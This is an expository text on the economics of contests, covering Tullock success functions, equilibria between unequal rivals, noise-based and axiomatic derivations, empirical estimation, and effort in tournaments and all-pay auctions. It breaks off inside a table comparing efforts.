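# Strategic contests with noisy performance: effort, commitment and the value of information

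## What a contest is and how its equilibrium is found

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend money, time or effort to win a prize, and the losers do not get back what they spent. Spending more improves a contestant's chances but usually does not guarantee victory. Examples in Konrad's *Strategy in contests* (2007) include marketing, litigation, promotion inside firms, research and development, elections, war and sport.

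In a promotion contest, perhaps the easiest kind to picture, several managers work long hours for a post that only one of them can get. *Dynamic Contests* (Konrad, 2010) describes how Jack Welch, then head of General Electric, arranged the competition to succeed him. More than six years ahead, he picked 23 candidates from inside the company, then cut the list to eight and later to three. The last three knew that they were competing with each other and that the losers would have to leave the firm. Similarly, farmers who want a subsidy and taxpayers who would have to fund it can both pay for lobbying campaigns, and neither side gets its money back, however the legislature votes. Runners in a foot race can't recover their months of training either, whether they win or lose.

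O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1984), in *Economic Contests*, define a contest as a situation in which a person's reward depends on how well they do relative to others. A salesman on commission is not in a contest, because his pay depends only on his own sales. He enters one when the firm offers a bonus to whoever sells the most.

### Origins of the models

One line of work on contests grew out of studies from 1954 and 1960 that put the welfare loss from monopoly in the United States at less than a tenth of one percent of national product. That seemed far too small to economists who thought monopoly a serious problem, and Gordon Tullock suspected that the studies had missed a cost. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) explains that a firm that could gain a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to force out its competitors would do so. Its accounts would then show a profit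 of $1, and nobody would notice the $99. Three journals rejected Tullock's paper on this cost before a fourth published it in 1967. Anne Krueger, who had probably not seen it, published essentially the same theory in 1974 and gave the name rent-seeking to spending resources to obtain a special privilege from government. Many writers then assumed that rivals for such a privilege would together spend its entire value. *Efficient Rent Seeking* (Tullock, 2001, first published in 1980) objected that this is not necessarily true, and its model now bears his name.

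Labour economists came to contests through the study of pay. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, observe that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president of a company, although his skills can hardly have tripled overnight. They explain the president's salary as a prize that need not match what he produces as president, because its purpose is to make him and everyone else work well in the junior positions. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, analyses what happens when one of several unequal rivals, whom he calls favourite and underdog, can fix their effort in advance.

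### The parts of a contest

A formal description of a contest specifies the contestants, the efforts open to them, a prize, the cost of each effort, and a rule that connects efforts to the chance of winning. Corchón's *The theory of contests* sets out the subject in roughly this way.

*Effort* is the costly input that a contestant chooses, such as hours, legal fees or advertising. The contestant bears its cost whether they win or lose. Contestants differ in how easy they find effort and how much they want the prize. A contestant's *type* is their strength in these respects. The examples below express it as the marginal cost of effort, which is the cost of one more unit, so a stronger contestant has a lower marginal cost.

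*Performance* is what contestants are compared on, and it combines effort with luck. In Lazear and Rosen's model, a worker's output is the sum of the skill the worker has acquired through investment and a random term that nobody controls. The worker with the larger output wins, so a worker who has invested more can still lose if the other is luckier by enough.

It is often convenient to skip performance and go straight from efforts to probabilities. The rule that does this is the *contest success function*. A common choice is Tullock's, and *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes his model of winner-take-all contests as arguably the most popular in the literature. If two contestants exert efforts x_1 and x_2, then in its simplest form contestant 1 wins with probability

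p_1 = x_1 / (x_1 + x_2).

This is called a *lottery contest* because it works like a raffle. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) has an example in which Alan and Bob buy tickets. If Alan buys three and Bob buys two, Alan wins with probability 0.6. If Bob then buys five more, Alan's chance falls to 0.3, even though he still has three tickets. If neither buys a ticket, the usual convention is that each has an even chance. The general Tullock contest raises every effort to a power r, called the decisiveness of the contest, before taking the ratio. With a higher r, a lead in effort increases the chance of winning by more. The lottery contest is the case r = 1.

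### Expected payoff and best response

A contestant's *expected payoff* is the probability of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of effort. With a prize of 1 and a marginal cost c_i, contestant i facing a rival j expects

x_i / (x_i + x_j) − c_i·x_i.

The formula assumes risk neutrality: a contestant regards a 60 percent chance of the prize as worth exactly 0.6 of it.

How much effort is worth making depends on what the rival does. An extra unit of effort raises contestant i's probability of winning at the rate x_j / (x_i + x_j)^2. The rate falls as x_i grows, so the first units of effort buy the most and later ones buy less. Contestant i should keep adding effort until the rate has come down to c_i, the cost of another unit. Setting the two equal and solving for x_i gives the *best response*, the effort that maximises the expected payoff against a given effort by the rival:

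x_i = √(x_j / c_i) − x_j.

If the rival's effort is 1/c_i or more, even the first unit of effort costs more than it brings in, so the best response is zero. Here are some best responses for a contestant with a marginal cost of 1 and a weaker one with a marginal cost of 1.5.

| Rival's effort | Best response at cost 1 | Best response at cost 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
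| 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns rise and then fall. Against a rival who barely tries, a small effort secures most of the available chance of winning. Against a rival who tries very hard, an extra unit of effort hardly changes the odds, so a player does better to exert less. Much of what is unusual about contests comes from this shape. Corchón points out that it puts them outside the standard results for games in which best responses only rise or only fall.

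### Solving a contest between unequal rivals

The contestants choose at the same time, so neither can simply look up the other's effort and respond. The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*: a pair of efforts, each of which is a best response to the other, so that neither contestant could gain by changing their own effort alone. Suppose the prize is 1, contestant 1 has a marginal cost of 1 and contestant 2 has a marginal cost of 1.5. In equilibrium both conditions for a best response must hold together:

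x_2 / (x_1 + x_2)^2 = 1

x_1 / (x_1 + x_2)^2 = 1.5

Adding the two equations gives 1 / (x_1 + x_2) = 2.5, so total effort is 0.4, and its square is 0.16. Substituting 0.16 into each equation gives x_2 = 0.16 and x_1 = 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.24. Contestant 1 wins with probability 0.24/0.4 = 0.6 and has a cost of 0.24, which leaves an expected payoff of 0.36. Contestant 2 wins with probability 0.4 and has a cost of 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.24, which leaves 0.16. The *favourite* in a contest is the player whose chance of winning in this simultaneous-move equilibrium is above one half, and the other player is the *underdog*. Contestant 1 is the favourite here.

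Neither contestant can gain by changing their effort. For example, if the favourite raised their effort from 0.24 to 0.34, their chance of winning would rise to 0.68, but their payoff would drop to 0.34. If the underdog went from 0.16 to 0.26, they would become slightly more likely to win than to lose, but their payoff would drop from 0.16 to 0.13. Zero effort by both is not an equilibrium either, because if the rival's effort were zero, the tiniest effort would win the prize for certain.

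The same steps work for any two marginal costs. With a prize of 1,

x_i = c_j / (c_i + c_j)^2 and p_i = c_j / (c_i + c_j),

and the expected payoff is p_i squared. A prize of V multiplies the efforts and the payoffs by V and leaves the probabilities alone. Corchón proves that this equilibrium is the only one.

If both contestants have a marginal cost of 1, each exerts 0.25 units of effort, wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.25. In the unequal contest, the underdog exerts much less effort (0.16) and the favourite slightly less (0.24), so total effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The favourite's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.36 because the rival is easier to beat.

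Tullock asked how much of a prize the rivals use up in competing for it. In an even match, two contestants spend half of its value between them. By Corchón's formula, n equal contestants in a lottery contest spend a total of (n − 1)/n of the prize, so ten would spend 90 percent. The old assumption that the whole value disappears is therefore a good approximation only when there are many contestants.

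Both contestants would often be better off if a coin toss decided the winner. Each would then expect 0.5, compared with 0.36 for the favourite and 0.16 for the underdog in the contest. By Corchón's condition, restated in terms of costs, the favourite prefers to compete only when the rival's marginal cost is more than 1 + √2, or about 2.4, times the favourite's own.

### Why both sides pay the same

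In the unequal example, the favourite and the underdog both spend 0.24. Their spending is equal for any pair of marginal costs, as long as both value the prize equally. In a lottery contest the odds depend only on the ratio of the efforts, so they don't change if both sides increase their effort by one percent. A one percent increase by the favourite must therefore raise the favourite's chance of winning by as much as a one percent increase by the underdog would lower it. Because both value the prize equally, each side gains the same amount from its own one percent increase. In equilibrium that gain equals one percent of what the side already spends, so both spend the same amount.

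Corchón's proof of this uses only one property of the lottery formula, that the units of effort do not affect the odds. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) derives a similar equality for rivals who fight several battles at once. It holds for every value of r, provided the contestants do not randomise their efforts. In a single contest with a prize of 1, each side spends r·p_1·(1 − p_1). With r = 1 and p_1 = 0.6, this is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

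A weaker contestant, then, does not necessarily spend less money. The underdog spends as much as the favourite and gets less effort for it.

A difference in how much the contestants value the prize affects effort in the same way as a difference in cost, because only the ratio of cost to value enters the best response. A contestant with a marginal cost of 1 who values the prize at 2/3 chooses the same effort as one with a marginal cost of 1.5 who values it at 1. Their payoffs and spending, measured in money, still differ. Two players who value the prize differently but have the same marginal cost no longer spend equal amounts.

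### More than two contestants

When there are more than two contestants, some may not find it worthwhile to take part. Corchón's condition implies that a third contestant facing the favourite and underdog above will exert effort only if their marginal cost is below 2.5, the sum of the other two's marginal costs. A newcomer with a marginal cost of 2 would join and win with probability 1/9, while the original pair's chances would become 5/9 and 3/9. A newcomer with a marginal cost of 3 would stay out, and the other two would behave as they did before. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for contestants who differ in how much they value the prize, and notes that at least two of them are always active.

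### When a contestant does not know the rival's type

So far both contestants have known each other's costs, but often they know only their own. An equilibrium must then specify an effort for each type of contestant, meaning each cost a contestant might have. Each type's effort must maximise its expected payoff, given the probabilities of the rival's types and the effort each would choose. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) applies this kind of averaging to a Tullock contest in which the contestants have private valuations of the prize.

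In a variant of the earlier example, everyone knows that Alan's marginal cost is 1. Bob's is either 1 or 1.5, with equal probability, and only Bob knows which. Bob knows Alan's cost, so he can use the ordinary best response. Alan does not know which effort he will face, so he adds effort until his marginal gain, averaged over Bob's two possible efforts, falls to his marginal cost of 1. In equilibrium, Alan exerts about 0.244, and Bob exerts about 0.250 if his cost is 1 and about 0.159 if it is 1.5. Alan's effort lies between the 0.25 he would choose if he knew Bob's cost was 1 and the 0.24 he would choose if he knew it was 1.5.

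## How noisy performance becomes a chance of winning

Economists have justified the lottery formula, x_1 / (x_1 + x_2), and similar formulas in two ways. One is to describe how effort and luck combine into performance, then work out how often each contestant comes first. The other is to list the properties that a reasonable contest success function should have, then find the formulas that have them. Both approaches mostly lead to the same two families. In the *ratio form*, a contestant's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the efforts, and in the *difference form* it depends on the difference between them. The choice of form affects results as basic as whether a contestant who makes no effort can ever win.

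### Luck that adds to effort

In Lazear and Rosen's rank-order tournament, performance is effort plus a random term, so contestant 1 performs at x_1 + ε_1 and contestant 2 at x_2 + ε_2. Contestant 1 wins if x_1 + ε_1 is the larger, which is the same as

ε_2 − ε_1 < x_1 − x_2.

Contestant 1 wins when the rival's advantage in luck, ε_2 − ε_1, is less than contestant 1's lead in effort, x_1 − x_2. If G(d) is the probability that ε_2 − ε_1 is less than d, contestant 1 wins with probability G(x_1 − x_2). Whatever the distribution of luck, this probability depends on the efforts only through their difference.

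The exact curve depends on the distribution. If each random term is normal with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two is also normal, with standard deviation σ√2. The winning probability then takes the *probit* form, Φ((x_1 − x_2)/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, a contestant who exerts 10 against a rival's 11 wins with probability 0.24, and so does one who exerts 1 against 2. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya suspect in *Contest Functions* that theorists have used the probit less than other forms because Φ has no simple formula.

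Another distribution gives a neater result. Suppose that each random term is below z with probability exp(−e^(−z)), which statisticians call the type I extreme-value distribution. Contestant 1 then wins with probability

p_1 = exp(k·x_1) / (exp(k·x_1) + exp(k·x_2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x_1 − x_2))),

with k = 1. Shrinking the noise raises k and makes the curve steeper around equal efforts. This is the *logit* or logistic form.

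### Luck that multiplies effort

To get the ratio form, let luck multiply effort instead. Contestant i's performance is x_i·θ_i, where the luck factor θ_i is below z with probability exp(−1/z). The performance is below t when θ_i is below t/x_i, and the probability of that is exp(−x_i/t). Differentiating gives the density of contestant 1's performance at t, which is (x_1/t²)·exp(−x_1/t). Contestant 1 wins with a performance of t if the rival's is below t, so adding up over all values of t gives

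p_1 = ∫ (x_1/t²)·exp(−x_1/t)·exp(−x_2/t) dt.

The two exponentials combine into exp(−(x_1 + x_2)/t). Substituting u = 1/t turns the integral into x_1 ∫ exp(−(x_1 + x_2)u) du, with u running from zero to infinity, and this equals

x_1 / (x_1 + x_2).

Each further rival adds another exponential, and so another effort to the denominator. If the luck factor is instead below z with probability exp(−z^(−r)), the same steps lead to the general Tullock contest, with x^r in place of x. Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, obtained the formula this way from what he calls the inverse exponential distribution. Jia and colleagues report that no other distribution of independent luck factors produces this formula when there are more than two contestants and luck multiplies effort.

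With r = 1, about one luck factor in a hundred is larger than 100 and the mean is infinite, so the lottery contest describes a competition in which freak results are fairly common. (The mean is finite if r is greater than 1, although Jia and colleagues write that it never exists.)

The ratio form is the logit form with effort on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of performance is log x_i + log θ_i, which is additive, as in the logit form, and log θ_i follows the extreme-value distribution when r = 1. Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, start from this additive version. An extra hour of work counts the same at every level of effort in the logit form, but counts for less in the ratio form when everybody already works long hours.

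Fu and Lu also extend the result to several prizes. Ranking contestants once by their noisy performance gives the same odds as a series of raffle draws in which contestants hold tickets in proportion to their effort and each winner's tickets are removed before the next draw. Suppose three contestants exert efforts of 3, 2 and 1. The contestant with effort 3 comes first with probability 3/6. If that happens, the contestant with effort 2 comes second with probability 2/3.

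### The best of many tries

Inverse exponential luck looks contrived, but the same formula also follows from a more natural model. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1996) studies firms that compete to produce the best innovation. In the simplest reading of the model, firm i pays for z_i experiments, each yielding an idea of random quality, and enters its best idea. If F(q) is the probability that a single idea is worse than q, then all z_i ideas are worse than q with probability F(q)^(z_i). Integrating as before gives firm i a winning probability of z_i divided by the sum of all firms' z.

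We can find the probability of winning without the integral. All the ideas come from the same distribution F, so each is equally likely to be the best. A firm that runs three of the five experiments therefore wins with probability 0.6, as Alan did with three of the five raffle tickets. This probability doesn't depend on F, so it doesn't matter whether brilliant ideas are rare or common.

In the multiplicative model, which is a special case, performance is below t with probability exp(−x/t). This equals exp(−1/t) raised to the power x, as though performance were the best of x draws. Fu and Lu conclude that the ratio form suits contests that reward each contestant's "best shot", such as the long jump, where only an athlete's longest jump counts. The argument requires all contestants to draw from the same distribution. As Kirkegaard (2020) points out in *Microfounded Contest Design*, a firm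 whose individual ideas tend to be better than its rivals' has a chance of winning greater than its share of the experiments. His model covers the rank-order tournament, the best-shot contest and the noiseless all-pay auction as special cases.

Kirkegaard also recounts an earlier derivation, by Hirshleifer and Riley in 1992. Luck again multiplies effort, but θ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it exceeds z with probability e^(−z). Contestant 1 wins if θ_2 is less than θ_1·x_1/x_2. For a given θ_1, the probability of this is 1 − exp(−θ_1·x_1/x_2), and averaging over θ_1 gives

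1 − 1/(1 + x_1/x_2) = x_1/(x_1 + x_2).

Exponential luck matches the lottery formula only when there are two contestants. With three contestants whose efforts are 2, 1 and 1, the first has a 0.533 chance of winning under exponential luck, compared with 0.5 under the lottery formula.

Exponential luck produces the ratio form for any number of rivals if the prize goes to whoever finishes first. Suppose that each firm in a patent race has an exponential waiting time until discovery, with a rate proportional to its effort. A firm's chance of being first is then its share of the total rate. Jia and colleagues describe a version by Baye and Hoppe in which the discount rate also appears in the denominator, because a late prize is worth less. As the discount rate approaches zero, the race becomes an ordinary Tullock contest.

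The outcome can be uncertain to contestants even when performance isn't random. In a model by Corchón and Dahm that Jia and colleagues discuss, a decision-maker always picks the contestant they prefer, but the contestants don't know the decision-maker's taste, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Contestant 1 wins if (1 − θ)·x_1 is greater than θ·x_2, which means θ is below x_1/(x_1 + x_2). Contestant 1's probability of winning is therefore x_1/(x_1 + x_2), which is again the lottery formula. With more than two contestants, this approach generally doesn't produce the usual forms.

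A small change to the noise model allows for draws. If a winner's performance must be at least c times the rival's, contestant 1 wins a two-player lottery contest with probability x_1/(x_1 + c·x_2). At equal efforts and c = 1.5, each side wins 40 percent of contests and the other 20 percent are draws.

Some contests, such as university admissions, have a huge number of participants and many winners. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, model the winners as everyone whose performance exceeds a cutoff, set so that the number of winners equals the number of prizes. They find that noisy performance can account for almost any reasonable success function if effort and luck may combine in any way. The range of possible success functions is much narrower if luck is simply added to effort.

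### What the axioms require

Derivations from noise explain where a formula might come from, but each depends on a particular distribution of luck that nobody observes. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, instead derives the formulas from axioms. Some are uncontroversial: the probabilities add up to one, more effort improves a contestant's chances, and swapping two contestants' efforts swaps their chances. The important one is *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that the outcome of a contest between any two contestants depend only on their efforts. Together with the requirement that chances in a smaller contest keep the proportions they had in the full one, it nearly determines the formula.

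To see why, pick one contestant as a yardstick and hold that contestant's effort fixed. Another contestant's odds against the yardstick can depend only on their own effort, x_i, so write the odds as f(x_i). In the full contest the chances must stand in the same proportions, and they must add up to one. Therefore

p_i = f(x_i) / (f(x_1) + f(x_2) + … + f(x_n)).

The function f, which economists call the impact function, measures how much a given effort counts. One more axiom determines its shape.

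A contest is scale invariant, as the lottery contest is, if multiplying all efforts by the same number leaves the chances of winning unchanged. The odds f(x)/f(y) must then equal f(λx)/f(λy) for any λ, so f(λx)/f(x) must be the same at every x. The only continuous increasing functions that satisfy this are multiples of x^r, which give the Tullock contest. A contest is shift invariant if adding the same amount to all efforts leaves the chances unchanged. In that case f(x + d)/f(x) must be the same at every x, so f must be a multiple of exp(k·x), which gives the logit. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterises the functions that satisfy a mixture of the two requirements, with both of Skaperdas's forms as special cases.

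Real contests may not obey the axioms. In an election, a third candidate may take votes mainly from the rival with similar policies and so change the odds between the other two. Jia and colleagues cite evidence that independence fails in many real contests. The usual test fits a logit model to all possible outcomes and then to only some of them, and checks whether the estimates agree. The axiom also restricts little when there are only two contestants, since there is no third one to be irrelevant. Yu (2026) notes in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* that the proofs need at least three contestants, and that counterexamples exist for two.

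### Unequal players and head starts

Skaperdas's contestants are interchangeable: equal efforts mean equal chances. Riis and Clark (1997), in *Contest success functions*, drop this requirement. They keep scale invariance and Luce's choice axiom, which says that a contestant's overall chance is the chance that someone from their group wins, times their chance within the group. The result is

p_i = a_i·x_i^r / (a_1·x_1^r + … + a_n·x_n^r),

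where a_i is a weight for how effective contestant i's effort is. In a two-player lottery contest with weights of 1.5 and 1, equal efforts give chances of 0.6 and 0.4. The weight might reflect a biased judge or, in a trial, the advantage of having the truth on one's side. Noise can produce the weights too, if the contestants' luck factors come from different inverse exponential distributions.

A weight does not help a contestant who makes no effort, because a_i times zero is zero. Yu's impact function, b_i + a_i·x_i^r, adds a *head start* b_i, which is the impact a contestant has before making any effort. In his example, three contestants have head starts of 1 and exert 2, 1 and 0, so their impacts are 3, 2 and 1 and their chances are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Doubling all efforts changes the impacts to 5, 3 and 1 and raises the first contestant's chance to 5/9, so scale invariance fails.

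Yu replaces it with a weaker requirement. Each contestant's effort reduces the other's chance of winning by some proportion, and the ratio of these two proportional falls must stay the same when all efforts are multiplied by the same factor. Suppose the first contestant's effort cuts the second's chance from 1/2 to 1/3, a proportional fall of 1/3, while the second's effort cuts the first's chance from 3/5 to 1/2, a fall of 1/6. The first fall is twice the second. If efforts double, the falls become 4/9 and 2/9, and the ratio is still two. Yu proves that this requirement, together with Luce's axiom and the condition that effort help, leads exactly to the form b_i + a_i·x_i^r. The head starts b_i disappear if an inactive contestant must also count as absent.

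It is less clear whether head starts can be derived from noisy performance. Kirkegaard objects that many models add a bonus to the impact function as if the organiser could see effort, when in a noisy contest the organiser sees only performance. Adding points to someone's performance does not in general produce Yu's formula. The best-of-many-draws model does produce it if a firm gets b_i experiments free, but this changes what the firm can do and leaves the rule for picking the winner unchanged.

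### Hirshleifer's case for the difference form

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought that economists had adopted the ratio form too quickly. Under it, a side that makes no effort loses everything to a rival who makes any effort at all. A country that surrenders, he argued, can usually expect to keep something, if only because the victor would find it costly to locate and carry off all the spoils. (His p can be a share of the prize as well as a probability.)

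He also thought that extra effort in battle should help most when it takes one's forces from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The logistic curve is steepest at that point, where the two efforts are equal. The ratio form is always steepest at an effort below the rival's. With r = 3, this is about 79 percent of the rival's effort, where the chance of winning is one third. With r of 1 or less, the first unit of effort raises the chance of winning the most.

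Hirshleifer's main argument is that peace (no effort by either side) can be an equilibrium in the logistic form but not in the ratio form. In the ratio form, as in the lottery contest, the tiniest effort would win against an opponent who makes none. In the logistic form, the first unit of effort raises the chance of winning by only about k/4. If the prize is worth V and a unit of effort costs 1, neither side gains by starting a fight as long as V is no more than 4/k. In his example, k = 0.04 and V = 100, so neither side makes any effort and each expects 50. In a lottery contest for the same prize, each would spend 25 and expect a net gain of 25.

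One-sided submission is also possible. With k still at 0.04, if the first player values the prize at 400 and the second values it at 100, the first exerts 65.8 in equilibrium and the second exerts nothing. Their chances of winning are 0.933 and 0.067, and their expected payoffs are 307.4 and 6.7. The second player exerts no effort because an extra unit never raises its expected winnings by more than one unit. This could not be an equilibrium in the ratio form, because a player facing no opposition could always do better by exerting a little less.

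In the logistic form, an extra unit of effort raises each side's chance of winning by the same amount. If the marginal cost of effort is constant at 1 and the two sides value the prize differently, positive effort cannot be a best response for both. Either at least one side exerts no effort or, when the values are close and large enough to justify effort, at least one side randomises. Hirshleifer remarks that Dixit appears to have overlooked this by assuming that every impact function leads to an equilibrium in which both unequal players exert effort.

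### The reply by Cubel and Sanchez-Pages

Hirshleifer later raised an objection to his own proposal. The logistic form gives 1,000 soldiers against 999 the same advantage as 3 against 2, although luck should matter more in the first case. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, argue that this is a fault of the logistic form, not of difference forms in general. They place the logistic in the ratio family because it preserves the ratios between the remaining contestants' chances when others drop out.

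They object to that property as well. It implies that a team with no chance of winning a tournament has no chance in a single match against any other team. Their alternative axiom sets the logarithm of the odds in a match between two contestants equal to the difference between their chances in the full contest. For two players, the formula they derive is

p_1 = 1/2 + (h(x_1) − h(x_2))/2,

cut off at 0 and 1, where h is an increasing function that can differ between players. If h is a multiple of log x, plus a constant, the formula is scale invariant, and the problem with the soldiers disappears.

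The table below gives contestant 1's chance of winning under all three forms. The values k = 0.693 and h(x) = 0.481·log x (natural logarithm) make the three forms agree on the first pair.

| Efforts of 1 and 2 | Ratio form, r = 1 | Logistic difference form | Logarithmic difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.476 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.333 |
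| 1 and 8 | 0.111 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |

A one-unit lead in effort raises the chance of winning much less at 11 against 10 than at 2 against 1, except in the logistic form. The logarithmic form is almost identical to the ratio form for small leads, but it makes victory certain for large ones, here for anyone who exerts at least eight times as much effort as the rival.

Judging by the last row, a good deal is lost in the reply. With logarithms, zero effort again loses for certain against any positive effort, so peace and submission are no longer equilibria. A linear h would bring back both the chance of winning without effort and the problem with the soldiers. The new axiom also has an odd implication. If two contestants both have some chance in a full contest of three or more, the weaker must have at least a 27 percent chance in a match between the two, because their chances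 in the full contest can't differ by more than 1.

The formula also removes much of the strategic interaction in contests. It adds separate terms for each side, so the gain from a player's extra effort doesn't depend on what the rival does, as long as neither player's chance of winning has reached 0 or 1. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages note that a risk-neutral contestant then has one best effort whatever the rival chooses. In the lottery contest, a player's best effort rises and then falls as the rival's effort increases.

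### Estimating the function from data

Jia and colleagues find that few studies have tried to use data to choose between these forms, and that the obstacles are serious. Researchers rarely observe effort, so they use stand-ins such as casualties in civil wars, troop numbers or, in laboratory experiments, the money that subjects put in. Morale, intelligence and logistics also help to win battles, and nobody knows how to add them to a count of soldiers. Errors in measuring effort bias the estimates.

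Causation can also run backwards, from results to effort. Jia studied NBA basketball games, where a team that has already secured first place in its division, or can no longer reach the playoffs, may stop trying. Within a game, coaches often replace their best players once the result is beyond doubt. He therefore dropped every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, and every regular-season game after March 31, when each team had about ten games left. The remaining data are cleaner but describe only the closer games. Another remedy is an instrumental variable, something that shifts effort without affecting the result in any other way, and researchers on conflict have used rainfall for this purpose.

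Even with a complete record of results, if the contestants fall into two groups and everyone in the first always beats everyone in the second, no finite estimate of their relative strengths fits best, because doubling the estimated strength of the whole first group always improves the fit. Team contests add complications because teammates may coordinate badly or leave the work to each other. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend contests between two individuals who know the prize and each other's characteristics, as the theory usually assumes. Tennis and boxing are closer to this than football or war.

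Telling the probit from the logit is harder still. With their scales matched, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, and distinguishing a 0.80 chance of winning from a 0.81 chance would take thousands of contests at the same pair of efforts. Jia and colleagues cite a 1965 comparison in which the probit predicted three data sets considerably better and a 1966 comparison in which the logit fit all six data sets better. A study of the 1986 National League baseball season found very little difference. Jia and colleagues suggest comparing models by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed results under one model divided by their probability under the other.

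The ratio and logistic forms should be easier to tell apart, since they give very different chances of winning for effort pairs such as 10 and 11 or 10 and 20. But the ratio form is the logistic form applied to the logarithm of effort, so a researcher who doesn't know whether a proxy for effort tracks effort or its logarithm can't tell which form the data support.

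## How noise, prizes and handicaps set the level of effort

An organiser who wants more effort can raise the prize or change the rules so that effort counts for more. Making the result depend less on luck often increases effort too, but it can reduce it when the rivals are badly matched.

### Noise and prizes in a tournament

In Lazear and Rosen's rank-order tournament, contestant 1 wins with probability G(x_1 − x_2), where G describes the difference between the two contestants' luck. Suppose the winner receives W_1 and the loser W_2, and call the difference V the prize spread. If both contestants have the cost function c(x), contestant 1 expects

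W_2 + V·G(x_1 − x_2) − c(x_1).

Extra effort pays until V·g(x_1 − x_2) equals the marginal cost c'(x_1), where g, the slope of G, is the density of the difference in luck. Equal players choose equal efforts in equilibrium, so

V·g(0) = c'(x).

Prizes affect effort only through the gap between them. Prizes of 3 and 2 therefore lead to the same effort as prizes of 1 and 0, although contestants would much rather enter the contest that pays 3 and 2. The term g(0) measures how often luck leaves two equally hard-working contestants almost level. It affects effort because working slightly harder changes the result only when they are almost level.

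If each contestant's luck is normal with standard deviation σ, the density of the difference in their luck at zero is g(0) = 1/(2σ√π). If effort x costs x²/2, its marginal cost is x, so equilibrium effort is V/(2σ√π), where V is the prize spread. For V = 1, effort is 0.282 when σ = 1 and 0.141 when σ = 2. Doubling the noise halves effort, so the prize spread must also double to keep effort the same.

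The formula stops working when there is too little noise. At σ = 0.25 it gives an effort of 1.13, which costs 0.64. An even chance of a prize of 1 is worth 0.5, so a contestant would do better to make no effort. Below a σ of about 0.28, this example has no *pure equilibrium*, meaning one in which nobody randomises.

The effect of adding rivals depends on the distribution of luck, which Drugov and Ryvkin (2019) study in detail in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*. With normally distributed luck, σ = 1 and the same quadratic cost, individual effort is 0.282 with two or three contestants, 0.257 with four and 0.154 with ten. If luck is instead equally likely to take any value in a fixed range, adding rivals leaves individual effort unchanged until there are so many that the effort is no longer worthwhile.

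### Equal players in a Tullock contest

In a Tullock contest, a higher decisiveness r means less noise. The earlier formula for spending in a two-player contest, r·p·(1 − p) times the prize, holds for any number of players. Each of n equal players wins with probability 1/n, so with a marginal cost of 1

x = r(n − 1)V/n².

Halving r halves effort. Three players each exert a ninth less than two would, but their total effort is a third higher.

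Each player expects V/n − x, which is negative if r is greater than n/(n − 1). A pure equilibrium with equal efforts therefore requires r to be at most 2 with two players, 1.5 with three and 1.11 with ten. At the limit, the players' total effort equals the value of the prize. For unequal players, *On the optimal design of biased contests* (Fu and Wu, 2020) proves that a unique pure equilibrium exists whenever additional effort has constant or diminishing impact and its marginal cost doesn't fall. In a Tullock contest with constant marginal costs, these conditions hold for every r up to 1.

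### The all-pay auction

As r grows without limit, or as the noise in a tournament vanishes, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort is certain to win. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) describes all the equilibria of this auction. None is in pure strategies, because a player who knew the rival's effort would either slightly exceed it or give up, and a rival who saw them give up would cut effort to almost nothing.

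Two equal players with a marginal cost of 1 each choose an effort at random, with every value between 0 and V equally likely. An effort of x in this range wins with probability x/V, so its expected payoff is V·(x/V) − x = 0. Every effort in the range gives the same expected payoff, so each player is willing to randomise. Each player's average effort is V/2, so their expected total effort equals the prize, V. With three or more equal players there are infinitely many equilibria, including some in which one player stays out, but Baye and colleagues show that total expected effort is V in all of them.

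With a prize of 1 and marginal costs of 1 and 1.5, as in the earlier lottery example, the underdog will never exert more than 2/3, because an effort of 2/3 costs as much as the prize is worth. The favourite picks an effort uniformly at random between 0 and 2/3. The underdog makes no effort with probability 1/3 and otherwise picks in the same way as the favourite. Average effort is 0.333 for the favourite and 0.222 for the underdog, for a total of 0.556, compared with 0.4 in the lottery contest. The favourite's expected payoff is 1/3 and the underdog's is zero.

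### When less noise lowers effort

For two unequal players in a Tullock contest, each player's spending c_i·x_i equals r·p_1·p_2·V. Equal spending means that x_1/x_2 = c_2/c_1, so the favourite's odds are θ = (c_2/c_1)^r to 1. Substituting the probabilities θ/(1 + θ) and 1/(1 + θ) gives

x_i = rVθ / [c_i(1 + θ)²].

The table gives the effort of a player with a marginal cost of 1 competing for a prize of 1. For the all-pay auction, it gives the average.

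| Contest | Rival's cost 1 | Rival's cost 1.5 | Rival's cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.091 |
| r = 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.172 | 0.097 |
| r = 1 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.083 |
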